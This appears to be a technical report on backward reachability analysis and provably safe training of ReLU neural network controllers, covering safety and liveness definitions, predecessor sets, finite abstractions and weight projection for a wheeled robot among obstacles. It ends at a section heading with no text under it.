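# Safe neural network controllers that must also reach a goal: predecessor sets and backward reachability

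## Safety, liveness and the states that can reach a goal

Backward reachability analysis, a technique from control theory and computer science, finds the states from which a system can reach a chosen target. It starts at the target, finds the states that can reach it in one step, then the states that can reach those in one step, and continues for as many steps as the task allows. Engineers use the result to design a controller that reaches a goal or to check an existing one. The controller is often a neural network, and it is hard to tell from its trained weights where it will take the system.

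A neural network controller can fail by steering a robot into a wall, or by avoiding every wall but never bringing the robot to its charging dock. A robot that stands still never hits anything, so preventing collisions does not ensure that the robot reaches the dock.

### The system and its task

Time runs in steps. The state x is a list of numbers that describes the system at one moment (for a wheeled robot, its two coordinates and its heading). At each step the controller picks an input u, and the next state is

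x′ = f(x, u, w)

where f is a known model of the system and w is a disturbance: a gust of wind, a slipping wheel, an error in the model itself. The designer does not know w in advance, only the bounded set it comes from. A neural network controller is a function π that reads the state and outputs the input, u = π(x). The task adds two regions of the state space, an unsafe set O made up of the obstacles and a goal set G that does not overlap it.

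Sun and Shoukry (2021), in *Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis*, write the task as two conditions on the path x(0), x(1), x(2) and so on:

- safety: at every time t, x(t) lies outside O;
- liveness: at some time t between 1 and T, x(t) lies in G.

A reach-avoid specification combines the safety and liveness conditions. A controller satisfies it from a set of initial states if every path that starts in that set meets both.

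The terms "safety" and "liveness" come from the study of computer programs. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) called a property a safety property if it states that something will not happen, and a liveness property if it states that something must happen. Robert Floyd had already shown in 1967 how to prove that a program never stops with a wrong answer (a safety property) and, separately, that it does stop (a liveness property). But few programs made of several interacting processes are meant to stop, as Lamport (2024) recalls in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, so both ideas needed a more general form.

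In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) gave the definition of liveness that the field still uses, along with a matching definition of safety. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of executions. A property is a safety property if every execution that violates it has a finite prefix after which no continuation satisfies the property. They call such a prefix "irremediable", and one that contains a collision is an example. A property is a liveness property if every finite prefix has some continuation that satisfies it. "The robot eventually docks" is a liveness property because a robot that has not yet docked may still do so later.

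Many useful properties are neither safety nor liveness properties. Alpern and Schneider's example is "until", which requires that an event of one type eventually happens and that all events before it are of another type. If the first type is "the state is in the goal" and the second is "the state is safe", the result is a reach-avoid specification with no deadline. It splits into a safety part (nothing unsafe before the goal) and a liveness part (the goal is eventually reached). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property splits this way. Given a property P, let P̄ be the smallest safety property that contains P, and let L be the set of all executions except those in P̄ but not in P. Then L is a liveness property, and P is the intersection of P̄ and L.

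The liveness condition above has a deadline T. If a robot has made T steps without visiting the goal, it has violated the condition whatever it does next, so by the 1985 definition "reach the goal within T steps" is a safety property. It isn't also a liveness property, because the only property that is both is the trivial one that every execution satisfies. *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç, 2023) gives the same test, that observing a finite prefix can always falsify a safety property but never a liveness property. *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (Henzinger, 1992) had already noted that a promise of something good "soon", within a fixed time, has many characteristics of safety, while the same promise without a time limit is a classical liveness property.

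Papers on learned controllers still use "liveness" loosely to mean reaching the goal, usually by a deadline, and this report does the same. The usage is understandable because, according to *From Liveness to Promptness*, designers tend to read "eventually" as a bounded wait whose length they have not fixed, and often won't accept a system whose wait has no bound.

Lamport's 1977 paper asserts that adding variables can turn any safety property into an invariant, a condition true in every state the program visits. For the deadline, one adds a clock and a flag that records whether the system has visited the goal, then forbids the states in which the clock shows T and the flag is still unset. In principle, a method for avoiding obstacles can then handle arrival too, though in a larger state space. The forbidden states can still be hard to avoid, because the controller has to make progress toward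 the goal, whereas avoiding a wall requires only some harmless move at each step.

### One step forward and one step back

Reachability analysis relies mainly on two operators. The successor operator, Post, maps a set S of states to all the states the system can reach from S in one step. The predecessor operator, Pre, maps S to the states from which the system can enter S in one step.

The next state depends on the control input u and the disturbance w as well as the current state x, so a definition of the states that "can" reach a goal must specify how u and w are chosen. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* (2023) describes two different sets that are both called backward reachable sets. One contains the states that a controller can steer into the target, and the other contains the states that cannot avoid entering it. A designer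 wants the first set when the target is a goal and the second when it is an obstacle.

If the controller has not been chosen yet and there is no disturbance, the question is whether some input leads from a given state into S. With a disturbance, a single input must lead into S whatever the disturbance is, and the states that have such an input form the controllable predecessor of S. *Controller Synthesis for Timed Automata* (Asarin, Maler and colleagues, 1998) uses this name and treats control as a game between a controller and its environment. In its smallest example, each side has two moves. For one choice of winning positions, the environment has a reply that defeats each of the controller's moves, so the controller cannot guarantee a win, even though each move would succeed against the other reply. For another choice, one of the controller's moves leads to a winning position whatever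 the reply.

Once training has fixed the network, u equals π(x) and only the disturbance varies, which leaves two predecessor sets. The may-predecessor of S contains the states from which at least one disturbance leads into S, and the must-predecessor contains the states from which every disturbance does. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) defines both for networks in a feedback loop, and uses the must-predecessor for goals and the may-predecessor for unsafe sets.

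In the table ∃ means "for some" and ∀ "for every".

| Set | Controller | States x that belong to it |
|---|---|---|
| Predecessor of S, no disturbance | still free | ∃u: f(x, u) ∈ S |
| Controllable predecessor of S | still free | ∃u ∀w: f(x, u, w) ∈ S |
| States that cannot be sure of avoiding S | still free | ∀u ∃w: f(x, u, w) ∈ S |
| May-predecessor of S | fixed, u = π(x) | ∃w: f(x, π(x), w) ∈ S |
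| Must-predecessor of S | fixed, u = π(x) | ∀w: f(x, π(x), w) ∈ S |

Authors differ in which of these they call the backward reachable set. Akinwande and colleagues use the name for a fixed network. They note that earlier work used it for a controller that may use any admissible input, and called the set for a fixed network the "backward projection set". Sun and Shoukry's Pre falls between these two definitions. A network built from rectified linear units (ReLUs, which replace negative numbers with zero) applies a formula u = Kx + b, with different K and b in different regions. Pre collects the states from which some K and b in a permitted family lead into the target. It is a may-predecessor in which the choice left open is the controller's formula, so it does not guarantee that the formula training produces will lead into the target.

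The order of the quantifiers also matters. In ∃u ∀w, the controller chooses first, and the disturbance may depend on that choice. Robust control uses this order deliberately. *A Forward Reachability Perspective on Control Barrier Functions and Discount Factors* (2023) lets the disturbance depend on the current control signal but hides the current disturbance from the controller, so that a guarantee holds in the worst case. This assumption is pessimistic, since real wind does not respond to control signals, but a guarantee proved under it also holds in every milder case.

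A room with a heating and cooling unit gives numbers small enough to do by hand. Let x be the deviation from the desired temperature in degrees, let the unit change it by up to 1 degree per step in either direction, let the weather change it by up to 0.5, and let the goal be a deviation of at most 1:

x′ = x + u + w, |u| ≤ 1, |w| ≤ 0.5, G = [−1, 1].

To guarantee landing in G, the controller must bring x + u into [−0.5, 0.5], so that the weather cannot push the deviation out of G. It can do so from any x in [−1.5, 1.5], and that interval is the controllable predecessor of G. A particular controller might cancel half the deviation, u = −x/2, up to the limit of 1 degree. Its must-predecessor of G is only [−1, 1], and its may-predecessor is [−2.5, 2.5]. At a deviation of 1.2 degrees, some controller could guarantee reaching G at the next step, while this one might reach G but is not guaranteed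 to.

If the weather can instead change the temperature by up to 1.2 degrees in either direction, the controllable predecessor is empty, because the possible outcomes for any single u span 2.4 degrees and the goal is only 2 degrees wide. A controller that could see the weather before acting (∀w ∃u) would succeed from every x in [−0.8, 0.8]. An analyst who swapped the quantifiers by mistake would certify those states for a controller that can't see the weather before acting.

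### From one step to many

For a controller that is still free, the states that can reach the goal in any number of steps come from repeating the controllable predecessor. Write CPre for that operator and start from the goal:

W₀ = G

Wₖ₊₁ = Wₖ together with the states outside O that lie in CPre(Wₖ).

Wₖ is then exactly the set of states from which some controller, seeing the state at every step, can bring the system into the goal within k steps while keeping it out of O, whatever the disturbances. The proof is by induction on k, and the case k = 0 is immediate. Assume the claim holds for k. A state that enters the set at stage k + 1 is safe and has an input whose every outcome lies in Wₖ, from which k further steps are enough. If a state is outside Wₖ₊₁, either it is unsafe or every input has some disturbance that sends the system outside Wₖ, where, by assumption, no controller can guarantee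 safe arrival within k steps. In both cases, no controller can guarantee safe arrival from the original state within k + 1 steps.

Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971), in *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes*, proved a result of this form for systems in which the disturbance adds to the next state. They took what they called a pessimistic viewpoint, treating "Nature" as an active adversary that picks each disturbance after seeing the controller's move. Each backward step first shrinks the target to the points that stay inside it under every disturbance, then finds the states that some input can move into the shrunken target. In the room calculation, [−1, 1] shrank to [−0.5, 0.5] and then grew to [−1.5, 1.5]. If the state must also stay in a permitted region at each time, they intersect each set with that region before taking the next step back.

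In their formulation, the state must lie in the target at the final time N. The iteration above allows arrival at any time up to the deadline, which is why it keeps Wₖ when it forms Wₖ₊₁. Published specifications differ on this, which matters when comparing results. Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, check that the last of their forward sets lies inside the goal. Sun and Shoukry accept arrival at any time from 1 to T. The backward test of Akinwande and colleagues requires all the initial states to be in the goal after some common number of steps, whereas their forward test lets each initial state arrive at a different time.

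The iteration also yields a controller. Each state in Wₖ first entered at some stage, and some input leads from it to a state that entered earlier. If the controller always applies such an input, the stage number falls by at least one at every step until it reaches zero, which is the goal. Alpern and Schneider associate liveness with this type of argument, in which a quantity keeps falling but cannot fall forever. Safety proofs rest on an invariant, a condition that each step preserves. The controller needs no memory because the right input depends only on the current state. For games on graphs, the course notes *AGV 11.2 -- Reachability Games* state as a theorem that one memoryless strategy wins from every winning position. An ordinary feedforward network has no memory either, so its form doesn't rule out a winning controller.

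In the room example, W₁ is [−1.5, 1.5] and W₂ is [−2, 2]. Each further step extends the set by 0.5 degrees at both ends, because the unit can change the temperature by 1 degree and the weather can cancel 0.5 degrees of that. A good controller therefore needs at most four steps from a deviation of 3 degrees. If the weather can cancel the unit's full effect, CPre(G) equals G, so the iteration adds no states and no controller can guarantee reaching G even from a deviation of 1.1 degrees.

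For a controller that training has already fixed, the must-predecessor replaces CPre. Under the half-cancelling controller, the must-predecessor of G is G itself, so the iteration adds no states. For example, if the deviation starts at 1.2 degrees and the weather always pushes it upward by 0.5, it falls to 1.1, then 1.05, then 1.025, getting closer to 1 at every step but never reaching it. The room stays safe throughout but never reaches its goal. A different controller, with the same equipment and weather, would have reached it in one step.

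### Which side to err on

Exact sets are rarely available. Bertsekas and Rhodes could describe theirs with finitely many flat faces when the system was linear and the given sets were convex polyhedra. They wrote that exact calculation is otherwise "extremely difficult if not infeasible", and approximated the sets with ellipsoids. Everett and colleagues say that computing exact reachable sets for a nonlinear feedback loop is intractable. Researchers therefore usually compute either an outer set (over-approximation), which contains the exact set, or an inner set (under-approximation), which lies inside it.

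Whether an inner or outer set is sound depends on the claim. To prove that a fixed network avoids an obstacle, the analyst computes the set of states that may hit it within the horizon and shows that it contains no initial state. This must be an outer set, because a set that is too small could leave out a state that crashes. To prove that the network reaches the goal, the analyst computes the set of states that must arrive and shows that it contains every initial state. This must be an inner set, because a set that is too large could include a state that never arrives. Akinwande and colleagues state this rule for their may and must sets. The rule also applies when the controller has not yet been chosen. The analyst then needs an inner set of the states that some controller can bring to the goal and an outer set of the states from which avoiding the obstacle cannot be guaranteed.

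Forward analysis is more forgiving. If an outer set of the possible future states lies inside the goal, so do the true future states, and if it misses the obstacle, so do they. One kind of approximation serves both claims, which may be part of the reason why most verification work on neural controllers runs forward. (Akinwande and colleagues themselves point to a different one, the difficulty of propagating sets backward through a network.)

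The rule still holds over repeated steps, because shrinking the target of a must-predecessor or a controllable predecessor never enlarges the result. An inner set computed from an inner set is therefore still an inner set. May-predecessors behave the same way with outer sets. However, the errors accumulate, and after many steps an inner set may be empty even though many states do reach the goal. A failed proof of this sort doesn't show that the controller is faulty, since the approximation may only have been too coarse.

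One common way to get computable sets is a finite abstraction. The designer divides the state space into finitely many cells, treats each cell as a node of a graph, and draws an edge from one cell to another wherever the model allows a one-step move between them. The backward iteration then becomes a search through a finite graph. Sun and Shoukry build the graph with an outer approximation of Post, because the exact one requires too much computation for a nonlinear system. If such a graph has no edge from one cell to another, no state in the first can move to the second in one step. If there is an edge, some states in the first cell may be able to make the move while others cannot, and where the approximation is loose, perhaps none can.

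## A wheeled robot among obstacles: finding and enforcing the safe controllers

Sun and Shoukry demonstrate their method on a wheeled robot that must cross a floor with obstacles on it. The state consists of the robot's position (p₁, p₂) and its heading θ, and the controller's only input is the steering rate u. In a time step of length τ the state changes as follows:

p₁′ = p₁ + vτ cos θ

p₂′ = p₂ + vτ sin θ

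θ′ = θ + τu

Here v is the forward speed, which the controller can't change, so the robot can't stay safe by standing still. The input u affects the next heading but not the next position, so in each step the robot travels a distance vτ in the direction it already faces. If a wall is less than that distance ahead, the robot will hit it.

A safe controller therefore has to avoid both the obstacles and every state from which a collision is inevitable. Sun and Shoukry find those states before training, work out which controllers keep the robot away from them, and then restrict the network to those controllers while it learns.

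### Why a ReLU network is a set of simple formulas

For a given state, each hidden neuron in a ReLU network is either on (positive) or off (zero). As long as this pattern stays the same, every layer only multiplies by fixed weights and adds constants, so the whole network reduces to a single formula, u = Kx + b. When the state moves far enough for some neuron to switch, K and b change. *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (2019) proves that in a network of any depth, the states that share a pattern form a convex polyhedron, called a linear region, described by one linear inequality per hidden neuron.

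*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) describes a small network with one input x and three hidden neurons. Between x = 0 and x = 1, its output is −x. At x = 1 another neuron switches on and cancels the slope, so the output stays at −1 until x = 2. Larger networks are also made of linear pieces, but have many more of them. According to *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2023), this structure lets researchers use linear programming (minimising a linear cost under linear constraints) to train, verify and shrink networks.

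For the robot, K has three entries, one for each part of the state, and b is a single number, so each formula the network uses is a point in a four-dimensional space. Sun and Shoukry bound this space and divide it into finitely many controller partitions, just as they divide the state space into cells. A network belongs to partition P on cell q if every linear region that meets q has its (K, b) in P. There are infinitely many such networks, with different weights and numbers of regions, but the analysis can treat them all as one case.

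Finite abstractions in control more often label their edges with ranges of inputs than with formulas, as Sun and Shoukry (2024) point out about earlier planners in *Neurosymbolic Motion and Task Planning for Linear Temporal Logic Tasks*. Formulas let the input depend on where the system is in the cell. For the system x′ = x + u and the cell [1, 2], any constant input moves the cell without shrinking it, so the next state could be anywhere in an interval of length 1. The formula u = −x + 0.5 sends every state in the cell to 0.5.

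### The posterior graph

For a cell q and a partition P, let Post(q, P) be the set of states the robot can reach in one step from some state in q under some formula in P. Sun and Shoukry's finite abstraction of the robot, the posterior graph, has an edge labelled P from q to q′ whenever the computed outer approximation of Post(q, P) intersects q′. One cell and one partition usually give several edges, because different starting points in the cell and different formulas in the partition can lead to different cells. The robot's equations contain no disturbance, so all of the uncertainty in the graph comes from the widths of the cells and partitions.

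Interval arithmetic is one way to compute such an outer approximation. Suppose the robot covers 0.4 metres in each one-second step, and q contains the states with both position coordinates between 1 and 1.5 metres and a heading between 0.5 and 1 radian. For simplicity, suppose also that P contains only formulas with K = 0 and a steering rate b between 0.2 and 0.4 radians per second. For these headings, the cosine lies between 0.54 and 0.88 and the sine between 0.47 and 0.85. Rounded outward, the next position therefore has p₁ between 1.21 and 1.86 and p₂ between 1.18 and 1.84, while the next heading lies between 0.7 and 1.4. If each cell spans half a metre in both position coordinates and half a radian in heading, this box overlaps two cells along each axis. The graph therefore gets eight edges from q with the label P, one of which leads back to q.

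The box is larger than the true set. To reach its far corner, the robot would have to head at 0.5 radians (where the cosine is largest) and at 1 radian (where the sine is largest) in the same step. If the cells were much smaller, the graph would contain edges to cells near that corner that the robot can never enter from q.

### Working back from the obstacles

The search for inevitable collisions begins with U₀, the set of cells that meet an obstacle. A cell counts as unsafe even if the obstacle covers only a small part of it. The set then grows by one rule:

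Uₖ₊₁ = Uₖ together with every cell q such that, for each partition P, some edge labelled P leads from q into Uₖ.

A cell joins the unsafe set when no partition is certain to keep the robot out of that set. The set can only grow and there are finitely many cells, so eventually a round adds nothing and the search stops. The final set, U, is the finite-graph version of the "states that cannot be sure of avoiding S" from the earlier table of predecessor sets. The choice of partition corresponds to the control input, while the exact position within the cell and the exact formula within the partition correspond to the disturbance.

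Near a wall, the first cells added to U are those in which the robot faces the wall at less than one step's distance. Every partition leads from there into the wall, because steering cannot change the robot's next position. One step farther back, the result depends on how sharply the robot can turn. A partition that steers straight leads to a cell already in U, but one that steers hard left may bring the robot to the same place with a heading that points clear of the wall. If all of that partition's edges lead to cells outside U, the starting cell stays outside U. If even the hardest turn leaves the robot facing the wall, the starting cell is added to U, and the same test applies another step back.

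For each surviving cell, Sun and Shoukry collect the partitions that remain usable:

P_safe(q) = the partitions P for which no edge labelled P leads from q into U.

In the example, P_safe for the cell two steps from the wall would contain the partition that turns hard left but not the one that goes straight.

Sun and Shoukry use these sets to guarantee safety through two results, Proposition 4 and Theorem 5. By Proposition 4, every surviving cell q has at least one partition in P_safe(q). If a surviving cell had none, each of its partitions would have an edge into U, so the rule would have added the cell in another round. But the search stopped only when another round added nothing.

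The second is that the surviving cells are invariant: a robot that starts in one of them never leaves them, provided that on every surviving cell q its controller belongs to a partition in P_safe(q). Suppose the robot is in a surviving cell q at time t and the controller belongs to P there. The input it applies comes from some formula in P, so the next state lies in Post(q, P) and hence in the outer approximation. Whichever cell contains that next state therefore meets the outer approximation, and the graph has an edge to it labelled P. No such edge leads into U, so the robot is again in a surviving cell at time t + 1. Repeating the argument covers every later time, with no deadline. Surviving cells contain no part of an obstacle, so the robot never hits one. (For the argument to work, leaving the partitioned region altogether must also count as unsafe. Otherwise the next state might lie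 in no cell at all.)

Over-approximating Post is sound because the proof requires only that the computed sets contain every state the robot can reach. An extra edge can put a harmless cell in U or remove a safe partition from P_safe(q), which leaves the designer with fewer options, but the remaining ones are still safe.

The surviving set can be much smaller than the set of states from which some controller could stay safe forever. The loose boxes and partly blocked cells are part of the reason. The method also requires one partition to work for a whole cell, and every formula in that partition to be safe there. Requiring every formula to be safe is strict, but it allows the analysis to come before training, when nobody knows which formulas the network will use. Smaller cells and partitions reduce the loss, but halving all the widths multiplies the number of cells by 8 and the number of partitions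 by 16, so the graph takes 128 times as many Post computations.

The theorem also covers only the model's time steps. Between two steps, the robot could clip the corner of an obstacle even if it is clear of the obstacle at both steps. Enlarging each obstacle by half the distance the robot travels in a step prevents this, because every point on the path between two steps is within half that distance of one end.

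### Forcing the network into a permitted partition

Ordinary training adjusts all the weights to improve a score, so the resulting formulas can lie anywhere in the space of controllers, including outside P_safe(q). Sun and Shoukry correct this with a weight projection that moves the trained network into a chosen partition P and is designed to change its output as little as possible.

A ReLU network is hard to correct because changing a hidden weight alters both the linear formulas and the boundaries of the regions where they apply. In Sotoudeh and Thakur's small example, changing one weight from 1 to 2 alters the formula on the last linear region and moves that region's left edge from 1 to 0.5. A fixed state can therefore fall in different regions as the weights vary, so the output there is no longer a linear function of the weights. Sotoudeh and Thakur note that repairing even a single layer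 is in general NP-hard. The exception is an output layer with no ReLU after it, which can be repaired by solving a linear program. They modify the architecture so that hidden layers can be repaired this way too. Sun and Shoukry keep the ordinary architecture and let the projection change only the output layer.

Write h(x) for the outputs of the last hidden layer, W for the output weights and c for the output constant, so that u = Wh(x) + c. On linear region i the hidden layers reduce to an affine formula of their own, h(x) = Hᵢx + gᵢ. Substituting gives the controller's formula on that region:

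Kᵢ = WHᵢ

bᵢ = Wgᵢ + c

The projection does not change the hidden layers, so the regions, Hᵢ and gᵢ are all fixed. The only unknowns are W and c, and both Kᵢ and bᵢ depend on them linearly. The partition P is a polytope, a bounded set described by linear inequalities, so requiring (Kᵢ, bᵢ) to lie in P on every region that meets q gives a set of linear inequalities in W and c. For the robot, P is a four-dimensional box, which gives eight inequalities per region.

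The projection also needs a measure of how far the output moves. Let ΔW and Δc be the changes to the output layer. At a state x, the robot's steering input changes by the sum of ΔWⱼhⱼ(x) over the hidden neurons j, plus Δc. The outputs of a ReLU layer are never negative, so

|change in u at x| ≤ Σⱼ |ΔWⱼ| hⱼ(x) + |Δc|.

Within one region, each hⱼ is affine in x, and so is the right-hand side, so it is largest at a corner of the region (or of the part of the region inside q). Checking finitely many corners therefore bounds the change over the whole cell (Proposition 6). For a controller with several outputs, the same bound holds with the terms summed over the outputs. By Proposition 7, minimising the bound subject to the partition's inequalities is a linear program, in which a few auxiliary variables turn the absolute values into linear constraints.

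Sotoudeh and Thakur's network can also show the projection at work. Treat its input as the state and its output as the control input, and let the cell be [0, 2]. Only two hidden neurons matter there:

u = w₁x + w₂ max(0, x − 1) + c, with w₁ = −1, w₂ = 1 and c = 0.

Suppose the permitted partition requires K and b to lie between −0.8 and 0. The network uses K = −1 and b = 0 on [0, 1], and K = 0 and b = −1 on [1, 2], so it breaks the limits on both regions. The output-layer parameters give K = w₁ and b = c on [0, 1], and K = w₁ + w₂ and b = c − w₂ on [1, 2]. The linear program returns w₁ = −0.8, w₂ = 0.8 and c = 0. The corrected network outputs −0.8x up to x = 1 and −0.8 after that, so it still switches at x = 1 and now satisfies the limits on both regions.

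In this example the bound on the change is 0.6, reached at x = 2, but the output moves by at most 0.2, because the changes in the two weights partly cancel and a bound made of absolute values ignores cancellation. The projection is therefore not quite the smallest possible correction. Setting w₁ = −0.8, w₂ = 0.7 and c = −0.1 also satisfies the limits and moves the output by at most 0.1, but the linear program does not select it because the bound for this setting is larger, at 0.8. Minimising the true change instead would also be a linear program, since the true change is also largest at a corner and depends linearly on ΔW and Δc there. The choice of objective does not affect safety, which depends only on the constraints.

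The linear program is easy to solve once someone has listed the linear regions, but listing them can be slow. In their 2024 article, Sun and Shoukry say that the listing takes polynomial time for shallow networks but may not for deep ones, and they suggest using existing enumeration software for the deep ones. They also keep each network small.

The projection may also have no solution. If every hidden neuron is off in some part of the cell, K is zero there regardless of the output weights, so no projection can put the network in a partition that excludes K = 0. If the partition contains a formula with K = 0, a solution always exists, because setting all the output weights to zero and choosing the constant to match that formula satisfies the constraints.

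### Training and projecting in turn

Algorithm 1 of Sun and Shoukry builds the projection into training. For one cell q and a chosen partition P in P_safe(q), it runs as follows:

1. Start with a ReLU network of a chosen size.
2. Train it by gradient descent, which may change every layer.
3. List the linear regions that meet q and solve the linear program for a new output layer.
4. Put the new output layer into the network and return to step 2, until the iterations run out.

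The hidden layers learn during step 2, so the linear regions move. Both stay fixed only while the projection computes its correction. Projecting repeatedly gives the hidden layers a chance to adapt to an output layer that obeys the limits. A single projection after training could leave them suited to the old output weights.

Every pass ends with a projection, so the resulting network belongs to P even if training goes badly. Safety doesn't depend on the score converging or on the training data covering every state. The method doesn't guarantee good performance, though. Each projection can undo part of the improvement from the gradient step before it, and the loop may settle on a mediocre controller.

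The training score can be almost anything. In the 2024 article, the gradient step uses proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning method. The reward penalises a quantity chosen by the user, such as energy use or deviation from an expert's action, and also penalises deviation from the control signal that the formula at the centre of P would give. The second penalty moves the network toward P during training, which should leave the projection with less to correct.

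When P_safe(q) contains several partitions, all of them are safe. Sun and Shoukry choose among them based on the goal, using a second graph called the predecessor graph.

### One controller from many small networks

Algorithm 1 produces a network for one cell. The full controller combines these local networks as modules. At each step, it finds the cell that contains the current state and applies the output of that cell's network.

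A single network for the whole floor would be much harder to constrain. Its output layer would have to satisfy the inequalities of every cell at once, and neighbouring cells may need quite different partitions. A linear region spanning two cells would have to use a formula allowed in both. Separate modules avoid these conflicts, and the combined controller can have many linear regions even if each module has few.

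Two neighbouring modules may give different outputs at their common border, so the combined controller can be discontinuous there, unlike a single ReLU network. The safety proof doesn't require continuity, because a state on the border belongs to both cells and either cell's module sends it to a surviving cell.

By Theorem 8, if Algorithm 1 has trained the module of every surviving cell with a partition from P_safe(q), the combined controller keeps the robot out of the obstacles from every starting state in the surviving cells. The theorem assumes that the model is right and that each linear program had a solution.

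This method requires the robot's equations and the obstacles' positions to be known before training, because P_safe depends on both. Sun and Shoukry's 2024 article relaxes these requirements by training a library of networks, one for each pair of cell and partition, with an approximate model and no map. Once the task is known, a planner builds the graph for the actual robot and floor and selects one network per cell. This works because the weight projection ensures that each network belongs to its partition, so the planner doesn't need to examine the weights. The model now includes a random error estimated from data, so the guarantee becomes a minimum probability of completing the task. Tasks can also be more complicated than reaching one goal, such as visiting one region and then either of two others while avoiding an obstacle.

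### Projecting the output instead of the weights

Some newer designs correct the control input at every step without changing the network's weights. Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers*, start from a control barrier function, a function of the state that is non-negative on a safe set and limits how fast the system may approach the edge of that set. At each state, this function gives linear inequalities that the input must satisfy. If the network's proposed input violates one, a final layer computes a few corrected inputs from explicit formulas and picks the one closest to the proposed input that satisfies every inequality. With a single input, such as the robot's steering, there is one candidate per inequality, so the controller doesn't have to solve an optimisation problem while it runs. However, the designer has to supply a valid barrier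 function, and finding one replaces Sun and Shoukry's search through the graph.

Barrier conditions of this kind define a convex set of inputs, whereas the safe choices often form a nonconvex set. For example, a robot can pass a pillar on the left or the right, but it would hit the pillar if it averaged the two. Sun and Shoukry handle this by assigning each cell to one partition before training. *ShardNet* (Chung and Kousik, 2026) instead makes the choice when the network runs. Its safe set is a union of polyhedra that varies with the state. A second network estimates which polyhedron is nearest to the proposed output, and a projection layer moves the output into it. Because every polyhedron in the union is safe, the output remains safe even if a wrong estimate reduces performance.

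Chung and Kousik tested their design on double integrators, which model a mass that the controller pushes back and forth. Their controllers stayed safe on all of the verified sets, with about a third of the objective loss of an earlier method that repairs unsafe networks after training. But their constructions rely on piecewise affine dynamics, and the wheeled robot's dynamics include sines and cosines, which aren't piecewise affine. Their controllers also solve a small quadratic program for each output, whereas Sun and Shoukry's robot looks up its cell and evaluates an ordinary network.

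## Getting the same robot to its goal: the predecessor graph and what training must supply

A controller that uses only partitions from P_safe(q) keeps the wheeled robot away from the obstacles forever, but may let it drive in circles. Sun and Shoukry use the predecessor graph to choose among a cell's safe partitions because the edges of the posterior graph don't reliably show whether the robot will arrive.

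### Why an edge does not guarantee a move

Suppose the posterior graph has an edge labelled P from q to q′. A robot in q whose controller belongs to P may still fail to reach q′ in the next step, for three reasons:

- Only some states in q may be able to make the move. A robot near the border crosses into q′, while one at the far side of the cell is still in q.
- Only some formulas in P may produce the move, and training may settle on a different one.
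- The move may be impossible from every state and under every formula. The outer approximation is larger than the true set, and the surplus alone may overlap q′.

An edge may apply to only a small share of the states in its cell. Consider the cell used earlier to illustrate interval arithmetic, which is half a metre wide and has headings from 0.5 to 1 radian. In each step the robot moves 0.4 metres and turns by 0.2 to 0.4 radians. One of the cell's eight edges leads to the cell diagonally ahead, with headings from 1 to 1.5 radians. At heading θ, the robot crosses both position borders from a fraction 0.64 sin θ cos θ of the positions in the cell. It must also turn to at least 1 radian, which some permitted steering rate achieves if θ is at least 0.6, and every permitted rate achieves if θ is at least 0.8. Averaged over the headings, about 25% of the states in the cell can make the move under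 some formula in the partition, and about 12% can make it under all of them. Training cannot raise the 25%, because that figure is already calculated with the best formula for each state.

Such edges do not weaken the safety proof, which rules out a partition even if only one state has a dangerous move. But a proof of arrival has to cover every state in the cell, and an edge may hold for only one of them.

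### A worked example on a line

A system with one state variable shows all three problems. Its state follows x′ = x + b, where b is a constant set by the controller. The cells are the goal [0, 1), q₁ = [1, 2), q₂ = [2, 3) and an obstacle [3, 4). The intervals are half-open so that every state lies in exactly one cell. The controllers form two partitions. In P₁, b lies between −1 and −0.6, and in P₂ it lies between −0.5 and 0.

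| From q₂ = [2, 3) | P₁ | P₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Post(q₂, P) | [1, 2.4) | [1.5, 3) |
| Safe at q₂? | yes | yes |
| States in q₂ that some b in P sends to q₁ | [2, 3) | [2, 2.5) |
| States in q₂ that every b in P sends to q₁ | [2, 2.6) | none |

Both partitions are safe in q₂ because neither can lead from there to the obstacle, and the posterior graph has an edge from q₂ to q₁ under each. But P₁ can send any state in q₂ to q₁, while P₂ can send only those in the lower half. P₂ also contains b = 0, under which the state never moves, so a network with b = 0 would be safe but never reach the goal.

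Within P₁, the outcome still depends on training. If b = −1, all of q₂ moves to q₁ in one step. If b = −0.6, states at 2.6 and above remain in q₂ after the first step and need another.

Now suppose the reachability software pads each Post set by 0.1 at both ends. Under P₁, the padded set [0.9, 2.5) overlaps the goal, so the graph gains an edge from q₂ to the goal, although no b in P₁ can take any state in q₂ there in one step. Under P₂, the padded set [1.4, 3.1) overlaps the obstacle, so the safety analysis discards P₂ even though it is safe.

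### The predecessor graph

Sun and Shoukry define the predecessor of a cell q′ under a partition P as

Pre(q′, P) = {x : there exists (K, b) in P with f(x, Kx + b) ∈ q′}.

The nodes of the predecessor graph are the surviving cells and the goal. An edge labelled P leads from q to q′ if P belongs to P_safe(q) and q overlaps Pre(q′, P). Unsafe partitions never appear as labels, so the designer can search the graph for a route to the goal without considering the obstacles again.

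Sun and Shoukry introduce the predecessor graph because an edge in the posterior graph does not mean that every state in q can reach q′. An edge in the predecessor graph does not mean that either, since it requires only that some formula in P takes some state in q to q′. The exact Post(q, P) overlaps q′ under the same condition, so with exact sets the two graphs would have the same edges between surviving cells once the unsafe labels were removed. The advantage of working backward is that the overlap of q with Pre(q′, P) is a region inside q, so the designer can measure how much of the cell the edge applies to. In the line example, the edge from q₂ to q₁ applies to the whole cell under P₁ and to half of it under P₂.

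In this construction, the goal is a single cell. On a regular grid, the goal's border may cut through several cells. In *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Peper, Kapadia and colleagues (2026) count a cell as part of the goal only if it lies wholly inside the goal, and as clear of obstacles only if every state in it is clear.

For each surviving cell q, Dist(q) is the number of edges on the shortest route from q to the goal in the predecessor graph. In the line example, Dist(q₁) = 1 and Dist(q₂) = 2.

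### Ranking the safe partitions

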